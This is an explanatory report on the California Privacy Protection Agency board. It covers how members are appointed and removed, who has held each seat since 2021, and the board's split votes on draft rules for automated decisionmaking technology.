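# The California Privacy Protection Agency Board: Seats, Appointments, Members and the Votes on Automated Decision Rules

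## How a board seat is filled, held and lost

The California Privacy Protection Agency, also called CalPrivacy, writes and enforces rules under California's consumer privacy law. Voters created it in November 2020 by passing Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, which amended the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA). The measure gave the agency "full administrative power, authority, and jurisdiction" to carry out the CCPA. The agency investigates businesses, imposes penalties and advises the public. It brings its cases before an administrative law judge, while the state Attorney General keeps the power to enforce the law in civil court, as the Attorney General's Office explained in *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments*.

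A five-member board governs the agency. It adopts regulations, decides enforcement cases and hires the executive director. Four state authorities choose its members. Between March 2024 and July 2025, while its membership was changing, the board's votes on one set of rules went from 3–2 to 5–0. Whether the new members explain that shift depends partly on the terms on which members hold their seats.

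The rules concern automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which is software that uses personal information to make, replace or shape decisions about people. They apply when a business uses ADMT for a significant decision, meaning one in a listed field such as lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The main dispute was over how to define ADMT. A broad definition covers a program that ranks job applicants for a human recruiter, while a narrow one covers only a program whose output replaces the recruiter's judgment.

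A regulation starts as a staff draft, often with advice from two board members. The board then votes to open formal rulemaking, which begins with a published proposal and a 45-day public comment period. Staff revise the text in response, and if the changes are substantial, the board sends it out for another round of comment. The board then votes to adopt the final text, and staff file it with the Office of Administrative Law, the state office that reviews regulations before they take effect. The process takes long enough for the board's membership to change. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Motions Introduced by the CPPA Board* records the votes on an early package of privacy rules. The board opened rulemaking in June 2022 by 4–0 with one member absent, approved revisions that October by 5–0, and adopted the rules in February 2023 by 4–0. Between the first vote and the last, one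 member had been replaced and another seat had become vacant.

### Filling the seat

Section 1798.199.10 of the Civil Code assigns each seat to an appointing authority. The Governor names the chair and one other member. The Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly name one member each. The section does not require confirmation, so the Governor's two appointees take office without a Senate vote. It set a 90-day deadline for the first appointments but no deadline for filling later vacancies.

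The law is oddly worded on expertise. Under section 1798.199.10, appointments "should" go to Californians with expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights. Under the next section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.199.15*, members "shall" have the qualifications, experience and skills that the job requires, particularly in privacy and technology. Consumer rights appears only in the first, weaker provision, which lawmakers have twice introduced bills to strengthen.

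Assembly Member Ed Chau introduced the first bill, AB 1490, in February 2021. The staff analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1490* (2021) treated the existing "should" as permissive and defended a mandate. It gave the example of an X-ray technician who had handled medical devices and records, and so might count as skilled in both technology and privacy, but knew nothing about consumer privacy. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, replied that "consumer rights" had no definition. They argued that a narrow reading would admit only people who had worked for consumer causes and would exclude some of the five members appointed that March. The committee's staff thought all five would qualify, as would a lawyer who had advised corporations on consumer law. Proposition 24 doesn't define any of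 the qualifications, so its text can't settle the disagreement.

AB 1490 passed two committees without a dissenting vote. Chau then asked to move it to the inactive file in June 2021, and it died there on February 1, 2022, according to Open States' *AB 1490* (2021).

The second bill became law, but without its provisions about the board. As introduced in February 2023, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 947* (2023) changed "should" to "shall" in the same sentence. Three weeks later, an amendment replaced the board provisions with a change to section 1798.140, which holds the CCPA's definitions, as the California Legislature's March text shows. The law enacted that October dealt only with the definitions, adding citizenship and immigration status to sensitive personal information, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 947 (Gabriel)* describes. The 2026 text in Counsel Stack's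 *California § 1798.199.10* (2020) still has "should", and its history lists no amendment since Proposition 24.

In practice, the appointing authority judges whether its own candidate is expert enough. The Legislature could tighten the wording by a majority vote with the Governor's signature, but Proposition 24 permits only amendments that are consistent with and further its purpose.

### Holding it and giving it up

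Board service is part-time work. Section 1798.199.25 pays members $100 for each day of official duties, adjusted every two years for the cost of living, plus expenses. Under board policy, about an hour of work is enough to claim the day. Members generally have other careers, though section 1798.199.15 bars any occupation incompatible with their duties.

Board members have no fixed term. Under section 1798.199.20, they serve "at the pleasure" of their appointing authority, which may replace them at any time without giving a reason. They may serve no more than eight consecutive years, so a member who joined in March 2021 must leave by March 2029.

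A member who resigns must do so in writing. Under the board handbook that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) adopted that December, the letter goes to the appointing authority, with copies to the chair and the executive director. For one year after leaving, a former member may not take a job with a business that faced an enforcement or civil action under the CCPA during the member's service or in the five years before the appointment. For two years, a former member may not accept pay to represent anyone in a matter before the agency with the aim of influencing it. The one-year ban does not stop a company that has faced no such action from hiring a member the day after he or she leaves, even if the company lobbied heavily on the rules.

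### What the chair controls

The Governor, not the board, chooses the chair. The chair draws up the agenda with the executive director, runs the meetings, speaks for the board to legislators and the press, and forms and dissolves subcommittees. If the executive director's post is vacant, the chair can act in the agency's name between meetings.

Each of these powers has a limit. When two members ask for the same agenda item, the chair must schedule it as soon as practicable unless a majority objects. The chair may present a position as the board's only if the board has adopted it. Subcommittees need the board's consent. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped write Proposition 24, asked for that condition in a debate recorded in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024). He called Jennifer Urban, then the chair, "wonderfully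 impartial" but could imagine a less impartial successor. Urban replied that the board already worked that way in practice.

Mactaggart objected more strongly to draft language that would have routed members' press and legislative contacts through staff. He said this took power away from whichever authority had appointed the member, and that one reason for having several appointing authorities was to have "different voices". His colleagues agreed to soften the language, and the handbook passed 5–0.

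Section 1798.199.35 lets the board delegate authority between meetings, except for rulemaking and the resolution of enforcement actions, which stay with the full board. When the board gave day-to-day powers to an interim executive director in December 2024, it let her hold probable cause hearings and certify regulations for filing with the Office of Administrative Law, but it could not let her adopt regulations. Staff can correct minor wording or withdraw a filing that looks legally risky, but the members had to approve every ADMT rule by recorded vote.

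### Why three members matter

The board needs a quorum of three of its five members to do business. Because three is also a majority, the Bagley-Keene Act, California's open-meeting law for state bodies, bars three or more members from discussing board business outside a public meeting. The board must ordinarily publish an agenda at least ten days before a meeting and keep to it.

A subcommittee of two members may meet in private, work through a draft with staff and advise the board. Its meetings must be public if it has a third member or the power to act for the board. The exception for two-member subcommittees gives their members unusual influence over a complicated regulation, since they may spend months on choices that their three colleagues first discuss in a public session with a full agenda. A two-member subcommittee worked on the ADMT draft in this way. In March 2023 the board adopted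 a policy that subcommittees should have limited subjects, specific assignments and clear timelines.

The number of votes needed to act is less clear than the quorum. With all five members present, a motion needs three votes. The handbook requires "a majority vote of the Board" for delegations but doesn't explain whether that means a majority of the five seats or of the members present. The difference matters only when attendance is thin. If three members attend, a majority of the seats requires all three votes, while a majority of those present requires two. The board has not had to resolve the question, because no motion on the California Privacy Protection Agency's list from June 2021 to November 2025 carried with fewer than three ayes.

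The board came close to lacking a quorum on July 14, 2023. One of the Governor's two seats had been empty since at least the previous December, and one of the four remaining members was absent. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023) records the moderator counting "three presents and one absence" and Urban declaring a quorum. The three members passed five motions. They took positions on pending bills, including the rewritten AB 947, authorized Urban to speak for the board on a bill about remote meetings, and delegated hearing and hiring powers to the executive director. The official tally for each motion is 3-0-1, meaning three votes in favor, none against and one member absent. The tally omits the empty seat.

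The meeting would have ended if any one of the three had left. The pandemic-era permission to meet remotely had lapsed, and Urban pointed out that a member who tested positive for COVID-19 could not join from home and so could not safely take part. She also said that travelling to the meeting was physically painful for her. If she had stayed at home, the board could not have acted that day. The vacancy also changed the balance among the appointing authorities. While it lasted, the Governor had one appointee on the board instead of two, and section 1798.199.10 did not require him to fill the seat quickly.

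### Independent, but removable at will

Section 1798.199.15 requires members to "remain free from external influence, whether direct or indirect", and to "neither seek nor take instructions from another". The next section lets an official dismiss them for any reason or none. The California Privacy Protection Agency's handbook reproduces both rules, and it exempts members' contacts with their appointing authorities from the rules on talking to other officials.

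The independence clause almost certainly comes from Europe. Article 52 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation imposes the same duty on members of national data protection authorities in nearly identical words, except that it says "anybody" where California's law says "another". Article 52 also contains the same ban on incompatible occupations. California's drafters did not adopt the regulation's job protections, however. Under Articles 53 and 54, members serve terms of at least four years, and a government may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job.

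The law instead spreads appointments among four authorities, and there is a good case for doing so. No single official can fill a majority of the board. The Governor's two members need a third vote from someone chosen by the Attorney General or the Legislature, and an industry that wins over one appointing authority has won two seats at most. This protects the board when its members broadly agree, but much less when they split 3–2, because one authority can then reverse the result by replacing one member of the majority. Democrats have also controlled all four appointing authorities for the whole life of the agency, so the authorities are less independent of one another than the statute alone would suggest.

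Because members serve at the pleasure of the officials who appoint them, an official can influence a vote without instructing anybody. A member who wants to stay can guess what the appointing official would like and vote accordingly. This doesn't breach the independence clause, which binds the member, not the official. Since a removal requires no reasons, an outsider may be unable to tell a punishment from a routine change. The problem is worse in enforcement cases, where the board is the final adjudicator and owes the parties an unbiased hearing. It is hard to call members independent, however upright they are, if a politician can dismiss them in the middle of a case.

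At-pleasure service can reasonably be defended for rulemaking, where policy judgments are unavoidable. Nobody elects the board, its rules can cost businesses a great deal of money, and at-pleasure service makes an official who answers to voters or legislators accountable for each member. This argument is weak for enforcement, and it does not explain why the statute forbids members to take instructions.

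The design also makes the voting record harder to interpret. An appointing authority may replace a member for reasons unrelated to a vote, or may influence a member's vote without replacing the member. Political pressure reached the board in 2025, so arrivals and departures alone cannot show how much influence the appointing authorities had.

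## Who has held the five seats since 2021

Eleven people have served on the board since March 2021, and six of them have left. Jennifer Urban, the chair, is the only one of the original five who remains. The appointing authorities publicized arrivals more carefully than departures, so some end dates are known only to within a range.

| Seat | Member | Appointing official | Start | End | Background |
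|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor (chair) | Jennifer Urban | Gavin Newsom | March 17, 2021 | In office | Law professor at UC Berkeley |
| Governor | J. Christopher Thompson | Newsom | March 17, 2021 | December 9, 2022 | Government relations; former U.S. Senate chief of staff |
| Governor | Vacant | | December 9, 2022 | August 2, 2023 | |
| Governor | Jeffrey Worthe | Newsom | August 2, 2023 | August 2025 | President of a real estate company |
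| Governor | Jill Hamer | Newsom | August 26, 2025 | In office | Lawyer; former chief executive and data privacy manager |
| Attorney General | Angela Sierra | Xavier Becerra | March 17, 2021 | October 2022 | Career lawyer at the state Department of Justice |
| Attorney General | Alastair Mactaggart | Rob Bonta | October 11 or 12, 2022 | In office | Real estate developer and privacy campaigner |
| Senate | Lydia de la Torre | Toni Atkins | March 17, 2021 | March or April 2024 | Privacy law professor |
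| Senate | Drew Liebert | Mike McGuire | April 2024 | In office | Lawyer on the Legislature's staff |
| Speaker | Vinhcent Le | Anthony Rendon | March 17, 2021 | Between January 27 and March 6, 2025 | Technology equity lawyer at a nonprofit |
| Speaker | Brandie Nonnecke | Robert Rivas | By March 6, 2025 | Between September 26 and the end of December 2025 | University technology policy researcher |
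| Speaker | Nicole Ozer | Rivas | December 2025 | In office | Civil liberties lawyer, formerly at the ACLU |

### The Governor's two seats

Urban came to the board from Berkeley's law school, where she directs policy work at a technology law clinic. She had founded a similar clinic at the University of Southern California. By December 2026 she had served five years and eight months, longer than anyone else, and she will reach the eight-year limit in March 2029.

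Newsom's other original choice, Thompson, had worked in politics and public affairs. According to the California Attorney General's Office, he had been a chief of staff in the U.S. Senate and an executive at the utility Southern California Edison before he joined LA 2028, the organizers of the Los Angeles Olympics. He formally resigned on December 9, 2022, after just under 21 months on the board, and told his colleagues a week later. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) noted in its announcement that he had recently become chief of staff to Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass. It didn't say he left for that job, though that is the obvious reason.

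The seat then stood empty for 236 days, until Newsom appointed Worthe on August 2, 2023, nineteen days after the July meeting at which only three board members were present. Worthe had run the Worthe Real Estate Group since 1993. *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 8.2.23* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2023) lists a hospital board, a university foundation and a sports commission in his biography, but no work in privacy, technology or consumer rights. The wording of the expertise clause was loose enough to allow his appointment. In *California governor appoints commercial real estate developer to privacy agency*, Brice (2023) of the regulatory news service MLex described Worthe as another established businessman joining an agency that already faced resistance from business. The earlier one was presumably Mactaggart, also a property developer.

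Worthe left after a little over two years. On August 26, 2025, Newsom named Hamer to the privacy board and Worthe to the board of the California High-Speed Rail Authority. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces appointments 8.26.25* (2025) lists both appointments but does not connect them or give a reason for the change. This looks more like a transfer than a dismissal, since a governor displeased with a member would have little reason to give him another board seat the same day. The announcement is consistent with either reading, though, because a transfer can also be a polite way to remove someone, and the board had adopted its ADMT rules only a month earlier.

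Hamer is the first holder of this seat with an evident privacy background. She trained as a lawyer and spent three decades at Primitive Logic, where her posts included chief executive and general counsel. She managed data privacy work at Logic20/20 from 2019 to 2022.

### The Attorney General's seat

Becerra chose Sierra in the month he left to run the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services. She had spent 33 years at the state Department of Justice, most recently as head of a division with more than 400 employees. Its privacy unit helped win the 2019 settlement with Equifax, the credit reporting company, over a data breach that exposed 147 million people's information.

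Becerra's successor, Bonta, kept her for about a year and a half before replacing her with Mactaggart. Accounts differ slightly on the date. Bloomberg Law's *Mactaggart Joins California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2022) cites a news release of October 11, 2022, while Grande's *Calif. Privacy Law Driver Tapped For Enforcement Board* (2022) puts the appointment on October 12. Mactaggart's own organization, Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022), also published his statement of thanks on October 12. He took up his duties immediately, according to *Mactaggart appointed to CPPA Board* (2022), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. His eight years therefore end in October 2030.

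Sierra moved to the Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board, a state body concerned with bias in policing. The move fit her background as a lawyer who had worked on police practices and civil rights, but neither Bloomberg Law nor IAPP reported whether she had asked for it or Bonta had wanted her seat for someone else.

Mactaggart, a campaigner who had helped write the privacy law that the agency enforces, replaced a career enforcement lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *‘I’m Not in Tech’s Pocket’* (2023) reported that he had spent more than $9 million on the ballot initiatives behind the law.

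### The Senate's seat

The Senate Rules Committee fills this seat, but in practice the Senate's leader, the President pro Tempore, chooses the member. Atkins nominated de la Torre in 2021. De la Torre taught privacy law at Santa Clara University, specialized in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and left the law firm Squire Patton Boggs to join the board.

She was still a member on March 8, 2024, when all five members voted. Liebert took the seat in April, and his first meeting was on May 10. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024), Urban says he started in "April of 2022". This is a slip or a transcription error, since she introduced him in the same remarks as a new member attending his first meeting.

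Urban thanked de la Torre warmly at that meeting but did not explain why she had left. IAPP's *New member of the CPPA Board appointed* gives the only available explanation, describing her as a member "whose three-year term ended in March". Proposition 24 sets no such term. The Senate may have had an informal understanding that the appointment would last three years, or IAPP may have assumed a term because her service lasted that long. If the Senate does appoint members for three years, Liebert's term would end in April 2027.

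The date of the board's formal resolution thanking de la Torre doesn't reliably show when she left. Urban had hoped to present a resolution in July 2024, but the California Privacy Protection Agency lists the vote under March 7, 2025, almost a year after Liebert's appointment.

Liebert had worked for the Legislature for more than two decades, including 18 years as chief counsel to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which handles many technology bills. His last job in the Legislature was chief of staff to the Senate majority leader. Mactaggart, who had worked with Liebert on legislation, welcomed him and described his commitment to privacy as well established.

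### The Speaker's seat

In 2021 Rendon chose Le, a lawyer at the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that works on racial and economic equity. His work there covered consumer privacy, internet access and algorithmic bias, and was closer to the subject of the ADMT rules than any other original member's day job.

Le, who had served for nearly four years, voted on January 27, 2025, according to a transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025). The agency's *Audio Transcription* (2025) of the March 6 meeting lists Nonnecke in his place. Rivas, Rendon's successor as Speaker, appointed her, according to *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board* from CITRIS, the University of California research center where she had founded a technology policy lab. The announcement does not mention Le, and his reason for leaving is undocumented.

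Nonnecke served the shortest time of any member, between six and a half and eleven months. She must have been present on September 26, 2025, because the board recorded five votes that day. Its next vote, on November 7, was 4-0-0, with no absence recorded. Her seat may already have been empty, but the board recorded the same tally in July 2024, when all five seats were filled, so the tally doesn't establish when she left.

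Rivas appointed Ozer in December 2025, according to CalPrivacy's published biographies. The agency announced the choice on Monday, January 12, 2026, according to UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school where Ozer directs a center on constitutional democracy. This explains why Smalley, in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board*, dated the appointment to that Monday. Smalley called Nonnecke "outgoing" but gave no reason for the change. Ozer previously spent more than 20 years at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, where she founded the technology and civil liberties program.

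### Do new officials bring new members?

Three of the six replacements came after the appointing office changed hands. With their first appointments to the board, Bonta replaced Becerra's member, McGuire replaced Atkins's, and Rivas replaced Rendon's. In the other three (Thompson to Worthe, Worthe to Hamer, and Nonnecke to Ozer), the official who had appointed the departing member also chose the successor.

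The dates weaken the suggestion that new officials set out to replace the members they inherit. Only McGuire moved quickly. Capitol Weekly's *New Senate leader announces leadership team, committee membership for 2024* (2024) reported his first committee assignments as Senate leader in February 2024, and Liebert was on the board by the end of April. Bonta waited about 18 months. Rendon was still making appointments as Speaker in April 2023, as Catalyst California (2023) announced. Rivas succeeded him at the end of that June and left Le in place for at least 19 months. An official who is free to replace a member but waits a year and a half is probably not acting on a firm wish to remove that member.

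In a fourth change of official, Monique Limón had succeeded McGuire as Senate leader by early 2026. Liebert was still on the board that November.

Newsom is the only appointing official who has not changed, and his two seats have had two replacements in about 11.4 seat-years, or one every 5.7 years. The other three seats have had four in about 17.2 seat-years, or one every 4.3 years. The difference is in the expected direction, but one more or one fewer departure could double or erase it. New officials have so far tended to choose their own members eventually, but six cases don't support a firmer conclusion.

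Only two of the six replacements happened between the board's 3–2 vote on the ADMT rules in March 2024 and its unanimous adoption of them in July 2025. Liebert replaced de la Torre, and Nonnecke replaced Le. Urban, Mactaggart and Worthe served throughout that period. Hamer and Ozer joined after the board adopted the rules.

### The board in December 2026

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November 5 and 6 lists Urban, Hamer, Liebert, Mactaggart and Ozer as the five members. It also includes a resolution honoring Nonnecke, roughly a year after she left. De la Torre was also thanked long after leaving.

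The board now has to find a new executive director. Tom Kemp, a technology entrepreneur who had volunteered on the Proposition 24 campaign, announced on November 24, 2026 that he was leaving. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported that he would start a new job, which he did not name, in January. Kemp started on April 1, 2025, so his tenure was closer to 21 months than the two years in the headline. While he was director, the agency launched a platform that more than 600,000 Californians have used to tell data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to delete their records.

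The previous search suggests a rough timetable. Ashkan Soltani, the agency's first director, announced his departure on November 8, 2024 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CPPA Executive Director To Depart in Early 2025*, 2024). The same day, the board approved a hiring plan that left parts of the process to staff but kept the final decision with the board. Tiffany Garcia, the chief deputy director, became interim director in January. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) announced Kemp's selection on March 14, 126 days after Soltani's announcement. At the same pace, the board would name Kemp's successor at the end of March 2027.

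By then the appointing offices will have begun new terms. Newsom cannot serve a third term and leaves office on January 4, 2027, when the governor elected in November 2026 takes control of his two seats. The Attorney General's term ends the same day. Bonta won his first full term in 2022, according to State AG Report, and the winner of the 2026 election will control Mactaggart's seat for the next four years. The statewide vote does not decide who controls the two legislative seats, because each house chooses its own leader. The newly elected Legislature convenes on December 7, 2026.

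The members in the Governor's two seats have so far served only under Newsom. From January, Urban and Hamer will serve at the pleasure of a governor who did not appoint them. If the new governor replaces both before the search for the next executive director ends, their replacements will cast two of the five votes on who gets the job.

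## The split over automated decision rules, 2021 to 2024

The board first asked for comments on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) in September 2021. The request also covered other subjects and brought in about 1,500 pages. Staff spent a full day of the 2022 public sessions on ADMT and asked for more comments in spring 2023. Soltani, then the executive director, later estimated that 90 percent of the comments had come from lobbying and advocacy groups, many of them from industry.

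Le and de la Torre formed the subcommittee that worked with staff on the new rules, for about two years by Urban's account, but they never agreed on an ADMT text. On March 8, 2024, according to an agency transcript, de la Torre told the board that the draft before it was the staff's and that the subcommittee had not approved it. Le started to reply, but Urban moved the discussion on, and neither Le nor de la Torre explained what they had disagreed about.

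The papers for an earlier meeting support de la Torre's account. In CPPA's *December 8, 2023 Board Meeting* (2023), the subcommittee's name appears in the titles of the revised drafts on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments but not in the title of the ADMT draft. The board therefore received its most disputed text without the backing of one of the two members who had worked on it longest.

All five members attended that December meeting, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. WilmerHale's *CPPA Discusses Cybersecurity Audit, Risk Assessment and ADMT Regulatory Proposals, Among Others* (2023) summarized the crowded agenda for the law firm's clients. The board voted 5–0 to send the ADMT draft back to staff for revision. It also let staff begin the paperwork on the audit rules, but Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, later explained that it had done no more than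 that. A legal update on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, had overstated the decision by reporting that the board advanced those rules to formal rulemaking.

The board voted unanimously for revision, but its members disagreed about how much to change. Some could vote for it wanting a much narrower rule, and others wanting a tidier one. Mactaggart had already complained in December that the definition of ADMT was far too broad. The open-meeting law then kept the five members from settling the matter in private. Each could talk to staff separately, and Urban and Worthe did. Mactaggart said in March that he had spoken to nobody since December, which weakens his complaint that the new draft was materially the same as the old one.

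### "Substantially facilitate"

Under the March draft, software counted as ADMT if it carried out a decision, replaced human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitated" it. The last phrase meant a person used the software's output as "a key factor" in deciding. Staff gave the example of a human reviewer relying mainly on a program's score of a consumer. They excluded calculators and spreadsheets, unless a business used them to get around the rules, for instance by letting a spreadsheet formula choose which employees to fire.

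The draft rules imposed duties on a business only when it used ADMT for a significant decision or for "extensive profiling", or when it trained ADMT that was capable of certain uses. Extensive profiling meant behavioral advertising and the systematic observation of workers, students or people in public places. The business had to notify people beforehand, let them opt out and explain the results on request. It could avoid offering an opt-out from a significant decision by letting people appeal to a qualified person with the power to overturn it. For hiring, school admissions and some other uses at work or in education, it could instead test the system for accuracy and discrimination. Another exception covered security, fraud prevention and safety.

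Mactaggart said the definition would make a credit report ADMT because the report is a key factor in deciding whether to grant a loan. Neelofer Shaikh, a staff attorney, answered that the CCPA exempts information covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and that the draft repeated the exemption for this reason. Mactaggart then described a loan officer who spends a long time on an application and looks at several software outputs before deciding. He said the draft would treat that as ADMT too, and he called the design "crazy".

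Neither example was well chosen. The draft also excluded information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, which covers much of what a lender holds about an applicant. But Mactaggart's objection still applies in other industries. A landlord who considers a tenant score along with references and pay slips, then decides for himself, could well be using the score as a key factor. Shaikh said the software had to play a "very meaningful role", but that phrase is as hard to apply as "key factor".

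De la Torre raised a smaller example from her own teaching. She asked whether she was using ADMT when a spreadsheet formula combined students' grades, weighted at 70 percent, with their participation, weighted at 30. Urban thought her grading standard determined the decision and the spreadsheet only did the arithmetic. Le said that de la Torre would fall below the law's thresholds anyway, but that a company could build a machine learning system inside Excel. They agreed that the example in the draft should distinguish a complicated formula from a simple one.

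Several outside speakers attacked the same words as too narrow. The California Nurses Association warned that hospitals would call their algorithms merely advisory, although nurses who overrode them risked discipline. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that a company could decide for itself that its software was not a key factor. The company would then have nothing to disclose, and nobody would know to challenge that judgment.

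Le shared this worry and called the phrase a potential loophole. He suggested a rule of thumb that if at least four-fifths of a company's decisions matched the software's output, the software was probably substantially facilitating them. The test usefully relies on records rather than on a company's description of itself. But it would also flag a careful reviewer who agreed with a good program, so it could only be a signal.

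### The comparison with Colorado and Europe

Mactaggart wanted the board to start again from Colorado's privacy law. He traced California's wording to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The word "solely" lets a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. Colorado's rules close this loophole by letting consumers opt out even if a person merely reviews the output, but the company may refuse the request if that person gives the data meaningful consideration and can change the result.

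Mactaggart argued that using software to help a person decide would trigger the opt-out under California's draft but remove it in Colorado. Le replied that the human appeal exception had nearly the same effect, because a business with a human in the process could decline opt-outs in both states. Mactaggart answered that Colorado did not regulate such a business, while California would regulate it first and then make it qualify for an exception. Le said this was wrong too, since a Colorado company that refuses an opt-out must still give the consumer information.

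Under the California draft, a landlord who considered each applicant carefully would still have to offer an opt-out or set up an appeals process. An applicant would get a human hearing only after being refused, and the person hearing the appeal might be inclined to trust the machine. Colorado's system puts human judgment earlier and requires less of the business. De la Torre also noted that the appeal exception applied to only two of the six situations on the staff's chart, so it could not make the two systems equivalent.

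Colorado law gave Mactaggart's position less support on risk assessments, in which a business weighs the dangers of its data processing against the benefits. Shaikh read out a Colorado rule that requires an assessment for profiling even when a human takes part in the decision. De la Torre pointed out that Colorado's statute requires one only where the profiling presents a listed risk, such as unfair treatment or financial injury. She also acknowledged that Colorado did not address training uses or give workers the protection she thought they needed.

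Colorado may have the better policy, but its law doesn't show how far California's voters meant their agency to go. Proposition 24 requires the agency to write rules on access and opt-out rights for ADMT, "including profiling". Shaikh read this as a broader instruction than Colorado's, which concerns profiling that contributes to legal or similarly significant decisions.

### Is a decision about a person a privacy matter?

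Mactaggart had a better argument in the text of the CCPA, which calls for risk assessments where the use of personal information presents a "significant risk" to consumers' privacy or security. He said that if "key factor" covered most software, almost every business subject to the law would have to do an assessment, whether or not its software threatened anybody's privacy. Le and Urban replied that the draft reached only significant decisions. Mactaggart listed the fields those decisions covered and said they amounted to "the economy."

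Le accepted the description but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that these were the decisions in which people most needed to know how a system had judged them and whether it was accurate, especially people with reason to think such systems were biased against them. He considered it a privacy harm if his data was used to make a wrong or biased decision about him. Urban supported him, arguing more generally that personal information is harmless until somebody uses it.

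Mactaggart thought this had drifted from privacy into social justice. He noted that consumers could already see and correct their data, and suggested that an automated system might be better for privacy than a human one. But the statute supports Le on the basic question, because a right to opt out of automated decisions would make little sense in a privacy law concerned only with keeping information secret. That right doesn't imply that every significant decision made with software needs a risk assessment, and Mactaggart's reading was more natural on that narrower point.

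### De la Torre's fear of a lawsuit

De la Torre voted no mainly because she worried that the rules might exceed the limited authority voters had given the agency. A court might then strike them down and leave the agency with less authority than it had started with. She said she had worked for privacy for more than ten years and sympathized with the workers and artists who spoke, but she preferred to succeed with modest rules first and then ask the Legislature for more power.

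De la Torre gave Mactaggart's opinion special weight because he had helped write the law, and she thought a court challenge would be much harder to defeat without his vote. This argument is weak because a court would ask what the voters enacted and give little authority to one drafter's later opinion of it. A 5–0 vote also gives a regulation no added legal force. Mactaggart said, "I don't think I'm that special," and Le observed that all their votes were equal. De la Torre's prediction that industry would sue over any overreach was better founded. Le and Laird said for the record that they thought the draft was within the agency's authority.

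She also wanted comments from the Governor's office before the vote, because of Newsom's executive order on artificial intelligence. Laird said that staff had briefed the office on the new version and that it had not commented. Le added that the order mostly concerned the government's own use of AI, so it did not conflict directly with rules for businesses. The Governor's two appointees, Urban and Worthe, were content to proceed without his office's view, while a member appointed by the Senate wanted to wait for it. This is evidence against any simple theory that members act for whoever appointed them.

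De la Torre proposed a two-month delay so that a new subcommittee, including Mactaggart and perhaps Worthe, could look for a text that all five members would support. Urban objected that a subcommittee would give two members a larger role than their colleagues, and said that every member could speak to staff individually. De la Torre doubted that speaking to staff would work. She had spent two and a half years asking them to change a different rule, on when a business may reuse data for a new purpose. She said they had told her they lacked the resources, and she had learned only that morning that they disagreed with her.

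Her vote depended partly on Mactaggart's. She was first in the alphabetical roll call, so she asked the others how they were leaning. She said she was inclined to vote no only after Mactaggart said he would. She had told the board that morning, several hours before the vote, that she was stepping down, so her departure was not a punishment for how she voted.

### Why three members went ahead

None of the three members in the majority claimed the draft was finished. Le thought some of the exceptions were too generous and that the phrase "access to" in the definition of a significant decision might be too broad. (The transcript attributes some of his remarks on the exceptions to Mactaggart, but they respond to Mactaggart's objection and must be Le's.) Le had been asking industry for better wording for three years and had rarely received any. He expected a formal comment period to produce it,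 and said it could bring him closer to Mactaggart's position.

Le also had a tactical reason to publish a broad draft. A rule's estimated cost falls when it is cut and rises when it is expanded. Industry takes part in public comment more than anyone else and would explain at length where the draft went too far. Groups that might want to expand a narrow draft had fewer resources to argue for it. Le was in effect treating the text as a starting point for negotiation, so his yes vote is poor evidence that he wanted to keep all of it.

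Urban argued that Mactaggart was judging one definition in isolation. She described it as "caged" by the draft's other requirements, which limited the businesses, decisions and uses covered and attached exceptions to the opt-out. She thought the revision had loosened the rules as a whole, and she was skeptical of some of the new exceptions. She did not feel equipped to perfect the wording and wanted to hear from people who used the automated systems. She said the board should revisit the rules if they worked as Mactaggart feared.

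This fairly answers the claim that the draft regulated all software, but it is less persuasive on complexity. A small company would have to work through every layer to learn that the rules did not apply to it, which is why Mactaggart valued simplicity.

Worthe took no position on the definition. He had asked staff to respond directly to Mactaggart's complaint and had heard two experts disagree about what the same words meant. He said that more months of the same conversation would not help and that the board should get more opinions. When de la Torre objected to moving ahead on a 3–2 vote, he told her that the meaningful vote would be on adopting the rules, and that he would worry if it were not 5–0.

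Urban had planned a single motion for the whole package, but Mactaggart asked her to separate the updates to existing regulations, which he supported. Those updates passed 5–0. The board then approved the motion on ADMT and risk assessments 3–2, with Urban, Le and Worthe in favor and de la Torre and Mactaggart against. Because that motion covered both subjects, the tally doesn't measure opinion on ADMT alone.

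### From March to November

The March motion allowed staff to advance the rules only to the start of the 45-day comment period. Staff still had to write a statement of reasons for each provision and an economic analysis for the state's Department of Finance to review. The board had agreed to review the complete package before holding a second vote on whether to open formal rulemaking. Laird expected to bring the package back in July. At Worthe's request, staff also agreed to finish a round of public information sessions by then.

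Soltani reported on July 16 that the sessions had been a success, but the board did not open rulemaking that day. The roll call records Worthe as absent. Urban, Le, Mactaggart and Liebert, de la Torre's successor, attended. Only Urban and Le were there from the March majority, so a motion to open rulemaking would have needed a vote from Liebert or Mactaggart. Worthe's absence may not explain the delay, since the economic analysis could also have held up the package.

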